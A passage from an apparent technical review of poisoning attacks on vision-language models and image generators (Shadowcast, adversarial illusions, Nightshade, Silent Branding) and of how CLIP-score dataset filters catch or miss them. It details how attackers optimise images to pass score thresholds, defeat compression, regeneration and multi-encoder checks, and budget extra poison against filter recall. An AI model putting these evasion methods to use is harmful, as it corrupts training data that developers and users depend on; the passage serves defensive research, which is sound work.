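| Half | 0.185 | 0.248 |
| Three quarters | 0.116 | 0.226 |
| All | 0.050 | 0.200 |

With ViT-L/14, DataComp's cut-off for the top 30 per cent is 0.243. When A and B differ, the pair fails that threshold after a quarter of the move, and after three quarters it would fail even a filter that keeps 90 per cent of the pool. When they are alike, the pair still passes the 30 per cent threshold halfway to A, and a complete move leaves it just below the top-half cut-off of 0.203.

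Xu and colleagues' four tasks probably differ a good deal in this respect. One of the Biden texts describes him in a suit and tie, giving a speech from a podium. If the picture of A shows Trump at a podium, everything in the text fits except the name. Hessel and colleagues found the score less reliable when a caption has only one wrong noun, though CLIP may do better or worse with the names of famous people.

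Another Biden text describes him in a military uniform, holding a sword. Few photographs of Trump would match that, so the score would fall further. Xu and colleagues paired the pictures of A and B at random, so the drop should vary between examples, even within one task. A filter with a single threshold might catch the pair with the sword text and miss the one with the podium text.

The pairs showing dashboard lights are probably harder to catch than those showing politicians, because both lights are small icons on an instrument panel and CLIP is poor at small details. The pairs showing children are the easiest to catch, because a text about an outdoor soccer game doesn't fit a picture of a child with a game console well.

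The food pictures fall somewhere in between. One text describes a bowl of avocados, tomatoes and zucchini, and a photograph of a hamburger and fries would contain at most some of these. But the text persuades by claiming that the food is healthy, and health isn't a visible object. The score would drop because of the missing vegetables, so it would probably drop less for a text that said little about ingredients and a lot about health.

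### Longer texts

The eight Shadowcast texts that Xu and colleagues published are shorter than most generated dialogues. They have between 19 and 61 words, so all or nearly all of each text should fit within CLIP's 77-token limit. Each one also mentions B in its first sentence, the part of a text that affects the score most.

The token window therefore matters less here than it did for the invented cat. When the victim's encoder scores a Shadowcast pair, it places the picture near a different scene, so the mismatch would begin with the first sentence of the text, and cutting off the end of a long text wouldn't remove it.

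A longer text can still shrink the fall when the curator scores each sentence separately and takes the average. The text about the bowl of vegetables has four sentences:

- The first lists the avocados, tomatoes and zucchini on a wooden table. It would score much lower for a picture of a hamburger.
- The second explains that vegetables contain fibre and vitamins. It names little that is visible in either picture, so its score might change only slightly.
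- The third mentions a sandwich that is rich in protein, and a hamburger is close to a sandwich.
- The last mentions a cup and a bottle, which could easily stand beside a hamburger too.

If the first sentence's score falls by 0.15 and the others stay the same, the average falls by less than 0.04. With six more sentences of general nutrition advice, the average would fall by 0.015. Averaging weakens the same-encoder check much as it hides a single false sentence.

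Long texts get lower CLIP scores, and a curator who lowers the threshold for them to compensate also makes it easier for a poisoned description to pass. The relevant comparison is between the poisoned pair and clean pairs with the same kind of text.

### Patch features and the pooled vector

The calculation so far assumes that the attacker moves the embedding that CLIP uses for its score. LLaVA-1.5 doesn't use that embedding. Its vision encoder divides a picture into a 24-by-24 grid and computes a vector for each of the 576 patches, plus a summary vector for the whole picture. CLIP takes the summary vector from the encoder's last layer, projects it into the space it shares with texts, and calculates the score from the result, called the *pooled* vector. LLaVA-1.5 discards the summary vector and passes on the 576 patch vectors from the second-to-last layer.

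Xu and colleagues say that F is the vision encoder but don't specify whether they matched its patch vectors or its pooled vector. The attack worked on a model that receives only patch vectors, so these must have moved far enough towards A to change what the language model learned. The pooled vector may not have moved as far.

The two are closely connected, however, because the last layer computes its summary partly from the previous layer's patch vectors, which are the ones LLaVA-1.5 uses. If every one of those vectors looked like A, the last layer would be drawing on information about A. But it also carries forward the previous layer's summary vector, which could still contain a good deal of B. The pooled vector would therefore probably move towards A, but perhaps not all the way.

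The reverse may also happen. If Xu and colleagues matched the pooled vector, it could have moved further than the patch vectors, and the CLIP score would respond more to the alteration than the language model does. These two possibilities correspond to a small and a large w in the table, and a filter would give very different results for each.

### The measurement that is missing

Xu and colleagues tested no defence and list this as a limitation. They expect that methods from image classification, such as filtering, will be hard to adapt because of the cost of large models and because the methods might make them less accurate. Searches of preprints turn up no measurement of Shadowcast's CLIP scores with the victim's own encoder, though one may exist elsewhere.

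The nearest evidence comes from *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), in which a CLIP-score filter removed none of the Shadowcast poisons. *TraceGuard* doesn't name the filter's encoder, but it uses ViT-B/32 to compute the features for its own method. If the filter also used ViT-B/32, this is the different-encoder case, where a pair should pass.

The missing experiment would be fairly small, and Xu and colleagues have published their code. For each poisoned example, it would compute three scores with the CLIP model that LLaVA-1.5's encoder belongs to: the clean picture of B with its text, the altered picture with the same text, and the picture of A with the same text. The first score minus the second is the actual fall. The third is the score that a complete move to A would produce, so comparing it with the second would show whether a small fall came from an incomplete move or from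 a text that fits both pictures.

One would also have to rank the altered pairs among the clean ones. With 3,500 clean pairs and 50 poisoned ones, dropping the lowest-scoring 5 per cent removes about 178 pairs. At best, these would include all 50 poisoned pairs and 128 clean ones, or 3.7 per cent of the clean data. If the alterations only moved the poisoned pairs from the middle of the ranking to the lowest fifth, the same filter might remove very few of them.

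A curator could also compare how two encoders rank each pair. An alteration that doesn't transfer barely changes a pair's score with ViT-B/32 but may lower its score with the victim's encoder, so a poisoned pair should rank higher with ViT-B/32. This comparison might catch a pair that passes both thresholds, and it would correct for texts that score low with every encoder. Clean pairs also rank differently between encoders, so an unknown number of them would look suspicious too.

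## Adversarial illusions: images optimized toward a chosen text

A Shadowcast pair passes a CLIP check because its text accurately describes its picture. An attacker can also choose a false text and alter the picture until the two embeddings agree. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, call such a picture an *adversarial illusion*. A person still sees the original photograph, so a human reviewer would recognize the pair as an ordinary dirty-label poison, but its CLIP score can be higher than that of any honest pair.

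### Wrong pairs that outscore right ones

For a picture x and a chosen text t, the attacker looks for a small change δ that solves

maximise cos(G(x + δ), T(t)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

G and T are the image and text encoders, and ε caps the change to any single pixel value, as in Shadowcast. The attacker maximises the CLIP score itself.

Zhang and colleagues attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two open models descended from CLIP that place images, texts and sounds in one shared space. They paired each of 100 ImageNet photographs with a randomly chosen class label, such as "A photo of a" followed by the name of something unrelated. The table gives the average scores, with the size of the change to the image on the 0–255 brightness scale.

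| Pair | ImageBind | AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph with its own label | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Photograph with a random label | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Random label, pixels changed by at most 1 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Random label, pixels changed by at most 4 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Random label, pixels changed by at most 8 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Random label, pixels changed by at most 16 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

Changing each pixel by a single brightness step gave mismatched image–text pairs about twice the average score of matching pairs. At 8 steps, the limit used in Shadowcast, the mismatched pairs averaged 0.92 on ImageBind. Contrastive training leaves the embeddings of matching images and texts far apart, so mismatched pairs can score much higher.

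The altered photographs also fooled a classifier that picks the label with the closest embedding. With ImageBind embeddings, it chose the attacker's label for 93 per cent of the photographs after a one-step change and for all of them after a four-step change.

One image can even score highly with many texts. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, used ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, the encoder inside LLaVA-1.5. Ten famous paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles and between 0.03 and 0.20 with each other's. A single image of meaningless patterns scored about 0.54 with all ten titles. A recognisable picture, changed by up to 15 brightness steps, scored between 0.45 and 0.49. Changes of 10 steps or fewer gave poor results, presumably because matching many texts is much harder than matching one. An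 attacker could post such an image many times with different captions, and LAION-400M's duplicate rule would not remove the copies.

Scores this high would stand out in a real dataset, but an attacker who controls the score can simply stop at 0.30.

### Encoders the attacker can't open

The results above assume that the attacker has the encoder's weights. Amazon sells access to its Titan embedding model but doesn't publish the weights, so Zhang and colleagues attacked it through queries. They changed the picture at random, asked for the new embedding, and kept the changes that helped. Titan then matched the picture to the attacker's label 30 per cent of the time. When they started the search from illusions they had made on open encoders, the rate rose to 42 per cent. The test covered only 50 pictures, each of which took roughly 20,000 queries and cost a little over a dollar.

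Fooling a classifier is easier than passing a filter, because the attacker's label only has to score higher than the other labels, while a filter requires the score to exceed a fixed value. Successful attacks on Titan had average scores of about 0.40 to 0.42, compared with 0.47 for Titan's matching pairs. Illusions made using only queries to the model fooled ImageBind 98 per cent of the time, but their scores averaged 0.26, below LAION-5B's threshold of 0.28. Zhang and colleagues had stopped the search as soon as the classification changed, and a longer search raised the average to 0.37.

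### How far the vector has to turn

A cosine threshold of 0.28 is a weak barrier because an image's vector can point up to about 73.7 degrees away from the text's vector and still pass. Two images that pass with the same caption could be more than 140 degrees apart.

The threshold is still strict for vectors that point in random directions. In 512 dimensions, nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to any given one, and a random vector would reach 0.28 less than once in 10 billion tries. That helps explain why the filter works on accidental mismatches, but an attacker doesn't choose a direction at random.

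Suppose a pair scores s = 0.22, which is an angle θ of about 77.3 degrees. The shortest way to raise the score is to turn the image's vector straight towards the text's. After a turn of δ degrees, the score is

new score = cos(θ − δ) = s · cos δ + √(1 − s²) · sin δ

Turning the image vector about 3.6 degrees toward the text vector raises a score of 0.220 to 0.220 × 0.998 + 0.976 × 0.062, or 0.28. The cosine between the old and new image vectors is cos 3.6°, about 0.998, so the encoder's representation of the picture has hardly changed. The same calculation gives these results for other starting scores.

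| Starting score | Angle to the text | Turn needed to reach 0.28 | Cosine with the old vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 77.3° | 3.6° | 0.998 |
| 0.20 | 78.5° | 4.7° | 0.997 |
| 0.09 | 84.8° | 11.1° | 0.981 |
| 0.05 | 87.1° | 13.4° | 0.973 |
| 0.00 | 90.0° | 16.3° | 0.960 |

Even a completely unrelated picture's embedding needs to turn only 16 degrees to pass the filter. Zhang and colleagues found that saving an ordinary photograph as a JPEG left its ImageBind embedding at an average cosine of 0.88 with the original, a turn of about 28 degrees. JPEG compression doesn't turn the embedding towards any particular text, so it rarely helps a bad pair, but it shows that routine image processing can move an embedding further than an attacker needs to.

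### Whether small pixel changes can get there

The geometry proves only that some vector near the original image's embedding passes the filter. Experiments are needed to determine whether any image has that vector, and whether one that looks like the original does. The answer differs between encoders.

For CLIP itself, the evidence mostly favours the attacker. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), who generated images by maximising the CLIP score in *FuseDream*, found that a simple one-step attack made an image's score much higher while barely changing the picture. They concluded that it is easy to maximise the score with small changes to any image.

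Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, had less success with newer models. They altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs so that a vision-language model would describe each one as another, randomly chosen photograph. The highest success rate was 47 per cent, on Granite-Vision, and the rate on Phi-3.5-Vision never exceeded about 2 per cent. Attacks that only had to make the description wrong succeeded at least 93 per cent of the time on all four models tested. The targeted attack was much harder than passing a CLIP threshold, since the altered picture had to produce a whole description of something else. Even so, the results show that moving an embedding away from its original position is far easier than moving it to a chosen one.

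Real attacks also turn the image vector farther than the short route in the table. In a later test of the ImageBind illusions, the altered pictures scored 0.72 with the attacker's text, up from 0.09. A direct turn would have been about 41 degrees, but the altered pictures had an average cosine of only 0.11 with their originals, or about 84 degrees. Freiberger and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.29 between their altered picture and its original. These attacks weren't optimized to stay near the original vector, so they don't show whether an attacker could have done so.

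Images optimized toward a chosen text may end up in unusual parts of the embedding space. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that image and text embeddings lie in separate shells, neither centred on the origin. An image vector that turns towards a text therefore heads out of the region where photographs normally lie. Cosine similarity doesn't detect this because, as *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) points out, it ignores how densely embeddings fill each part of the space. A curator could look for image vectors in unusual places, but a turn of 3.6 degrees might be too small to stand out.

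### Passing the check and still poisoning the model

Zhang and colleagues attacked trained models and did not poison any training data. An illusion that passes the filter works as poison only if the model then learns something wrong from it, which depends on the victim encoder.

An attacker might pair a photograph of a dog on a beach with the caption "a bowl of soup", then alter the photograph until the encoder used for the CLIP-score check places it near the caption. If the victim uses the same encoder and keeps it frozen, the language model receives features that resemble soup, with a caption about soup. It learns nothing false about dogs, so the change that gets the pair past the check also makes the poison ineffective. This assumes that the features the language model receives change along with the vector CLIP uses for the score.

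If the victim's encoder is different from the filter's and the alteration doesn't transfer to it, the language model receives dog features with a text about soup. The pair then works as a normal dirty-label poison that has a high CLIP score. Poor transfer between encoders usually protects against such attacks, but here it helps the attacker.

The outcome is harder to predict when someone trains a new CLIP model from scratch on the filtered pairs. The new encoder could learn to connect the caption with the dog, which is what the attacker wants, or with the faint pattern in the pixels.

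The angle calculation also applies to a Shadowcast attacker whose pairs are checked with the victim's own encoder. If the altered picture of B matched A's embedding exactly, and a picture of A scored 0.05 with the text about B, the pair would fail. But the table shows that a vector with a cosine of 0.973 to A can score 0.28. If A and B are alike and a picture of A scores 0.20, a vector with a cosine of 0.997 to A can reach the same score. Shadowcast would find such vectors only by luck, but an attacker could add the score to the objective and search for a picture that is close to A and passes the check.

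In theory, the two aims conflict only slightly. But the changes for both have to fit within the same few brightness steps per pixel, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Freiberger and colleagues tested the combination. Combining them should be easiest when the check and victim encoders are unlike each other, because changes aimed at one then barely affect the other.

### Scoring with several unlike encoders

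A curator can require a pair to pass with more than one encoder. Zhang and colleagues measured how often illusions made with one encoder fooled another, keeping all changes to the images within 16 brightness steps. The results depended heavily on the network's *architecture*, or basic design. OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, comes in one version built on a vision transformer (ViT), like ImageBind's image encoder, and another built on an older design called ResNet-50, like AudioCLIP's.

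| Encoders used to make the illusion | Success on ImageBind | Success on AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP with ViT | 100% | 1% |
| OpenCLIP with ResNet-50 | 0% | 88% |
| Both together | 100% | 90% |

A second encoder with a different architecture would have stopped nearly every illusion made for only one encoder. An attacker can remove that protection by optimising for both, which reduced the success rate only slightly. The AudioCLIP results come from a partly trained version of the model, and the illusions did not transfer to the fully trained version.

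Transfer isn't always this clear-cut. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), an attack on AI shopping agents that uses altered product images, the success rate was 82 per cent on CLIP's ViT-L/14, 52 on EVA-CLIP, 45 on SigLIP and 39 on InternViT. The paper describes these rounded figures as preliminary, but they suggest that using a different encoder may halve the success rate rather than stop the attack. Some attacks are also designed to transfer. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) generates its alterations using encoders with many architectures and training methods, and tests them only on encoders outside that collection.

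Filters are harder to fool when the attacker doesn't know which encoders the curator uses. Without any queries to Titan, only about 3 per cent of the illusions made on open encoders worked on it. If a curator, unlike LAION, keeps one encoder private and publishes no scores, attackers can't query that encoder.

Which extra encoder helps depends on the attack. An illusion with a false text should score low with an encoder the attacker didn't consider, whereas only the victim's own encoder might reveal a Shadowcast pair. To guard against both, a curator would need to score pairs with the victim's encoder and a dissimilar one. Requiring pairs to pass more encoders also discards more clean pairs, since encoders disagree about those too.

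### Compressing, recolouring and re-scoring

Another approach is to change the image slightly before scoring it, in the hope of destroying the attacker's pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that JPEG compression cut the success of their illusions from 100 to 5 per cent on ImageBind and to 27 per cent on AudioCLIP. When they included compression in the attack, success after compression rose again to 88 and 94 per cent respectively. These new illusions had an average score of 0.40 on ImageBind after compression, so they would still outscore most matching pairs.

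Another test compared each picture's embedding with those of altered copies, such as blurred or rotated ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.88 for ordinary pictures and 0.37 for illusions. For the compression-proof illusions it was 0.78, close enough to the ordinary pictures that the two groups overlap.

Liu and colleagues had already proposed averaging the CLIP score over many randomly altered copies of an image. This defeated their simple attack, because a change then has to raise the score on most of the copies. When they maximised the averaged score between a generated picture of a dog and the text "A photo of a cat", the dog visibly turned into a cat. A stronger attack might raise the averaged score without such a visible change, given how consistent the compression-proof illusions were.

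Another test is to convert the image to greyscale. In *FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), this sharply lowered the scores of optimised images, and a detector based on the drop was 91 per cent accurate. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to keep both the score high and the drop small. But an attacker could try to optimise the colour and greyscale versions together, much as Zhang and colleagues did with compression.

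Freiberger and colleagues trained a classifier to detect the traces their attack leaves, and it was 99 per cent accurate on a test set in which half the images were manipulated. Poison is much rarer in a real dataset. If 500 pairs in a million were poisoned and the classifier had a 1 per cent error rate on both poisoned and clean pairs, it would catch about 495 poisoned pairs and also flag about 10,000 clean ones. A curator might well accept losing those clean pairs, but the classifier was trained on one kind of attack and may miss others.

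Zhang and colleagues also considered changing the encoder to guarantee that any pixel change below a certain size has only a limited effect on the embedding. They show that no size limit works, because some changes that alter what a picture shows are smaller than others that leave it looking the same. They expect training the encoder on altered pictures to make it noticeably less accurate.

### Regenerating the image and taking a vote

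Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, published a stronger defence in November 2025. It uses a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. The rebuilt picture keeps the visible content and loses most of the attacker's fine pattern. The procedure is:

1. Pass the picture through the VAE ten times, with some randomness in the code, to get ten slightly different versions.
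2. Run each version through the encoder and whatever model uses its output.
3. Take the most common answer.

They tested the defence on Zhang and colleagues' ImageBind illusions. An image generator drew a new picture from each embedding, and a classifier labelled the result. Without the defence, the classifier gave the attacker's label 62 per cent of the time and included it in its top five guesses 90 per cent of the time. With the defence, these figures fell to 0 and 2 per cent. The classifier then gave the correct label 43 per cent of the time and included it in its top five 68 per cent of the time, about the same as for clean pictures without the defence (42 and 66 per cent).

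The similarity to the attacker's text matters most for a dataset filter, and it fell from 0.72 to 0.12. The vote did not contribute to this drop, because a single pass through the VAE also gave 0.12. Using ten versions improved the image generator's labels, but a curator who only needs a score could regenerate each picture once.

Plain JPEG compression also brought the similarity down to 0.12, so the VAE's main advantage is how well it resists an attacker who knows about it. When Akbarian and colleagues included the VAE in the attack, most attempts ended with a similarity below 0.19. Without the VAE, the attack generally exceeded 0.8. This is encouraging, but 0.19 is only about 5 degrees from 0.28 in angle, and a better attack might close that gap.

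Tests have often overstated how well earlier defences of this kind work. *ADBM* (2024) found that earlier tests of purification with diffusion models, another way to regenerate images, used attacks that were too weak. *Keep It Real* (2025) makes the same criticism of the field in general. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression as a defence on images of web-shop pages, and accuracy under attack fell from 40.0 to 8.3 per cent when the attacker took the compression into account.

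The VAE took about 0.3 seconds per image, under 2 per cent of the 18 seconds that the rest of the pipeline needed, but a dataset filter has no such pipeline. At the speed Hessel and colleagues reported, CLIP scores a pair in about 0.015 seconds, so regenerating the image would make the check take about 20 times as long. For DataComp's 12.8 billion pairs, 0.3 seconds each comes to about 122 years on one graphics card, or 44 days on a thousand. Regenerating only the 30 per cent that pass an ordinary CLIP filter would take 13 days on a thousand cards, and ten versions of each could take ten times as long. These estimates are rough, because the diffusion model that Akbarian and colleagues also tried needed nearly ten times as many operations as the VAE but ran in 0.11 seconds.

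The cost hardly matters for visual instruction tuning. Regenerating the 3,500 images in the Shadowcast experiments would take less than 20 minutes.

However, regeneration could make a Shadowcast pair harder to catch. Its text accurately describes the visible picture, so a regenerated picture without the attacker's pattern should match the text well and pass the filter, even if the filter uses the victim's own encoder. A curator who then trained on the original picture would still train on the poison. Scoring both versions would be safer. A large drop in score after regeneration would suggest an illusion, and a large rise would suggest that the pattern had been lowering the score of a matching pair.

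## Nightshade and Silent Branding: alignment filters tested on poisons for image generators

Researchers who poison image generators have tested a CLIP filter on their poisoned pairs, which Xu and colleagues did not do for Shadowcast. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion train on captioned images from the web, which developers often filter by CLIP score. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that breaks a single concept in such a model. For example, the poisoned model might draw a cat whenever a user asks for a dog. As with Shadowcast, the user's request needs no special phrase.

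Nightshade needs few poisoned examples because it only has to outweigh the clean pairs for one concept, and even a huge dataset contains few pairs for most concepts. Shan and colleagues counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a 600-million-pair subset of LAION-5B. Over 92 per cent of the nouns each appeared in less than 0.04 per cent of the pairs.

Shan and colleagues released Nightshade to help artists and companies deter AI developers from using their pictures without permission. People downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. The "attacker" may therefore be an illustrator protecting a portfolio, but the filter's task is the same.

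### From cat pictures to altered dog pictures

Shan and colleagues first tried a dirty-label attack, which pairs pictures of cats with captions about dogs. In a model trained from scratch on a million pairs, 500 poisoned pairs made 77 per cent of the generated pictures show the wrong thing, and 1,000 raised this to 92 per cent. These rates come from a CLIP classifier, and human raters put them slightly higher.

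Nightshade starts with a real photograph of a dog and its real caption. The attacker alters the photograph slightly so that the generator's image encoder gives it features like those of a cat. All the altered photographs imitate typical pictures of a cat, so they push the model in the same direction, whereas clean pairs vary a lot and partly cancel each other out. The attack succeeded 70 to 80 per cent of the time with 50 poisoned pairs, and more than 84 per cent of the time with 200. Shadowcast works the same way on the encoder of a vision-language model.

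### What the filter caught

Shan and colleagues made 300 poisoned pairs for each concept and tested several defences. One was an *alignment filter*, their name for filtering by a CLIP-type score. They set it so that it wrongly removed 10 per cent of clean LAION pairs. *Precision* in the table is the share of removed pairs that were poisoned.

| Defence | Attack | Precision | Poison recall | Fall in attack success |
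|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment filter | Dirty-label | 91% | 89% | – |
| Alignment filter | Nightshade | 63% | 47% | Under 4 points |
| Removing pairs with high training loss | Nightshade | 73% | 47% | Under 5 points |
| Looking for unusual training gradients | Nightshade | – | Under 32% | – |
| Replacing all captions | Nightshade | – | – | Under 6 points |

The filter works well on plain mismatches. It also does better than chance on Nightshade, removing poisoned pairs almost five times as often as clean ones.

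Precision would be much lower in a real dataset, where poison is rare. A recall of 47 per cent, a false-positive rate of 10 per cent and a precision of 63 per cent imply a test mixture with fewer than three clean pairs for each poisoned one. If 300 Nightshade pairs were hidden among 100,000 clean ones, the same filter would remove 141 poisoned pairs and 10,000 clean ones, a precision of 1.4 per cent. For dirty-label pairs, precision would be 2.6 per cent. A curator therefore could not use the filter to identify who had posted poison.

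A stricter limit on false positives can make a detector miss nearly all poisoned images. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) studies a related attack on the preference data that developers use to refine image generators. A check based on image embeddings ranked poisoned images as more suspicious than clean ones about 81 per cent of the time. With false positives limited to 1 per cent of clean images, it caught 6.4 per cent of the poisoned ones.

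### Why removing half is not enough

A filter that catches 47 per cent of 300 poisoned pairs leaves 159. On the newer Stable Diffusion XL, Nightshade succeeded 85 per cent of the time with 100 poisoned pairs, 96 per cent with 200 and 97 per cent with 300. Removing about half of the 300 pairs therefore lowers its success rate only slightly. The filter would have to catch 83 per cent to leave 50 pairs, and even 50 succeed most of the time.

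The filter also removes clean pairs, which helps the attacker slightly. In the model trained from scratch, each concept had an average of 2,260 related clean pairs. After the filter removes a tenth of them, 2,034 remain, so the 159 surviving poisoned pairs equal about 8 per cent of the clean ones. Shan and colleagues found that a ratio of about 2 per cent was enough, on average, for the attack to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time.

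An attacker who knows the filter's recall can also add more poison to make up for it:

pairs to post = pairs that must survive / (1 − recall)

The filter catches 89 per cent of dirty-label pairs, so an attacker who needs 1,000 to get through has to post about 9,100, roughly nine times as many. It catches 47 per cent of Nightshade pairs, so an attacker who needs 200 to get through has to post about 380, less than twice as many.

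### Two encoders trained for different tasks

Shan and colleagues attribute the low recall to poor transfer between image encoders. The image encoder in a generator like Stable Diffusion is trained to compress pictures so that a decoder can rebuild them, which requires fine detail. A CLIP-type model is trained to match pictures with texts and tends to capture what a picture shows overall. An alteration that makes a dog look like a cat to the generator's encoder may therefore have little effect on the CLIP-type model.

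This explanation is plausible, but the 47 per cent removal rate suggests that the alteration does have some effect on the check encoder. The original photographs and captions came from LAION-5B, so they had already passed a CLIP filter. Without the alteration, the new filter should remove about 10 per cent of them, as it did with other LAION pairs. Part of the difference may come from how Shan and colleagues prepared the pairs. They chose captions that focused on the concept and cropped the photographs to squares, which can cut off things the caption mentions. They don't report scores for the same cropped photographs without the alteration, which would show how much of the difference the alteration caused.

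*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) offers some support for the idea that the picture's content mostly survives. It examined the features of a network built to detect such alterations and found that protected images still grouped by what they showed. The evidence is indirect because these weren't CLIP's features.

Shan and colleagues suggest that a developer could build a customised alignment model that responds to the poison as the generator does, but they leave this to future work. Such a model would place the altered dog photograph near cats, so the photograph would match its dog caption poorly and the filter would remove it. Unlike LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, Stable Diffusion's image encoder has no matching text encoder, so someone would have to train one.

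A customised check would probably not need to match the attacker's model exactly. Nightshade pairs made with one generator still succeeded at least 72 per cent of the time on the three others that Shan and colleagues tested, so the generators respond to the alterations in similar ways. But an attacker who knew about the check could try to make images that both pass it and fool the generator, as with the illusions made for two encoders.

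Developers might also be able to detect poisoned pictures with the decoder that comes with the generator's image encoder. They could encode and decode each training picture, then use an ordinary CLIP model to score the result against the caption. If the generator's encoder represents the dog as a cat, the decoded picture should look less like a dog and score lower. This is untested, and the alteration may change the features enough to mislead training without visibly changing the decoded picture.

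### New captions, word counts and a detector for the alteration

A developer can replace all the captions with model-written ones instead of checking them. Shan and colleagues did this with BLIP, and the new captions often named the poisoned concept or something close to it. BLIP still recognised the dog, so the pair still taught the generator to link "dog" with cat features. This result matters more now than in 2023, because Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* that current image generators train on detailed captions written by vision-language models.

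Defenders could also look for a sudden rise in captions about one concept. Shan and colleagues compared random samples of 500,000 image–text pairs from LAION-5B, two at a time, and found that the frequency of more than 19 per cent of concepts differed by over 30 per cent. Adding 300 poisoned pairs changed the frequency by less than 30 per cent for over 91 per cent of the concepts they attacked, so ordinary variation would hide most attacks.

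A detector trained to recognise the alteration itself works much better. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained such a detector, LightShed, on poisoned examples they made with publicly available protection tools. In their tests, it identified 99.98 per cent of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. It can also remove the alteration, which lets a developer train on the image. They found that one model could cover several tools, but LightShed depends on patterns that known tools leave behind, so an attacker with a private method would be harder to catch.

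### A logo that no caption mentions

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, poison image generators without hiding anything from the encoder. They aim to make a model put a particular logo into pictures whose prompts don't ask for it. They had noticed that a generator reproduces things that recur in its training pictures, even if no caption mentions them. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on pictures that all included the same toy, with captions that left it out, the toy also appeared in pictures of "a cozy campfire scene".

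In the Silent Branding attack, an automatic image editor finds a place where a logo would look natural, such as the front of a backpack, and paints it there in the style of the picture. The caption stays the same. The attacker then shares the dataset on a website where people look for fine-tuning data. The logo is visible in the edited picture, and a person who knows it can find it.

Jang and colleagues edited two datasets, one of varied pictures generated by Midjourney and one of 78 tarot cards. For comparison, they made a crude version by pasting logos of similar size in random places. They report how much the edits changed the CLIP score between picture and caption, but not the scores themselves.

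| Measure | Midjourney, pasted | Midjourney, blended | Tarot, pasted | Tarot, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in CLIP score with the caption | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Cosine between edited and original picture | 0.935 | 0.970 | 0.946 | 0.967 |

A change of 0.008 is about the size of the difference in median score that Li and colleagues found between accurate and damaged long captions. Even the pasted logos, which human reviewers spotted easily, changed the score by at most 0.015, so a CLIP filter would probably miss most of those too.

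The second row shows that the logo changes CLIP's image embedding. A cosine of 0.970 means the picture's vector turned by about 14 degrees. If it had turned directly away from the caption's vector, a score of 0.30 would have fallen to about 0.06. The score barely moved, so almost all of the turn must have been in directions that don't matter for this caption, which describes a backpack on a hill and isn't contradicted by a logo.

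Jang and colleagues conclude that CLIP filtering is easy to evade, because a picture that matched its caption well before the edit still matches it afterwards. If an attacker edits only well-matched pictures, filtering even raises the poisoned share of the dataset.

That share matters a great deal because the attack needs much more poison than Nightshade does. With the Midjourney pictures, the logo appeared in 45 per cent of generated images when every training picture contained it, 26 per cent when half did and 10.5 per cent when a quarter did. Few people could poison that much of a web-scale dataset, so the main risk is to people who download a small dataset from a stranger. The attack needs less poison if it targets one subject. When Jang and colleagues put the logo only on backpacks, poisoning 5 per cent of the dataset gave a success rate of 48.5 per cent.

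Testing the finished model with CLIP would not reveal the problem either. Pictures from the poisoned model had an average CLIP score of 0.313 with their prompts, compared with 0.314 for a model fine-tuned on the original data. If people post these pictures online, the logo can spread to other models. Jang and colleagues trained a second model on pictures generated by the first, and its pictures also contained the logo.

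### Hiding from the encoder, or from the caption

Nightshade images pass the filter when its encoder doesn't detect a change that affects the generator. A better choice of encoder could fix that, at least until attackers adapt. With Silent Branding, the encoder detects the change but the score doesn't reflect it, so a customised alignment model would probably pass the same pairs. Regenerating the images wouldn't help much either, because a method that preserves visible content will preserve the logo.

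Jang and colleagues argue that a defence has to look at many pictures together, since each one is harmless alone and only the repetition is suspicious. When they showed GPT-4o several pictures at once and asked about the set, it often found the logo, and then recognised the same logo in later pictures. It still missed some poisoned pictures, and they considered the method too expensive for large datasets.

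New captions might work better against Silent Branding than they did against Nightshade. The logo spreads because the captions don't mention it. If a captioning model wrote "a backpack with a red logo", the generator could link the logo to those words and might draw it less often when a prompt doesn't mention a logo. Jang and colleagues did not test this, and a short caption would probably leave out a small logo in the background.

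## TraceGuard: one CLIP-score filter against nineteen attacks

Shan and colleagues tried their alignment filter on two attacks against image generators. The broadest direct test of a CLIP-score filter appears to be in a September 2026 preprint by Li and colleagues. They compared a plain CLIP-score filter with their own filter, TraceGuard, and two other published filters on 19 poisoned datasets. The CLIP-score filter removed nearly all the poison from six of the datasets and very little from the other thirteen.

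All the figures come from the developers of a competing method, who set up and ran the baselines themselves. Some of their baseline results differ sharply from those in the original papers.

### The setting and the cut-off

Li and colleagues took the attacks from earlier papers and generally kept the poisoning rates used there. Eight attacks poison data used to train a CLIP-style model or adapt one to image search. Nine, including Shadowcast, poison data used to fine-tune a vision-language model. The last two come from work on image encoders that learn without text, so the team gave each image a caption made from its class name. Every filter had to clean the data before training, without knowing whether any of it was poisoned or how much.

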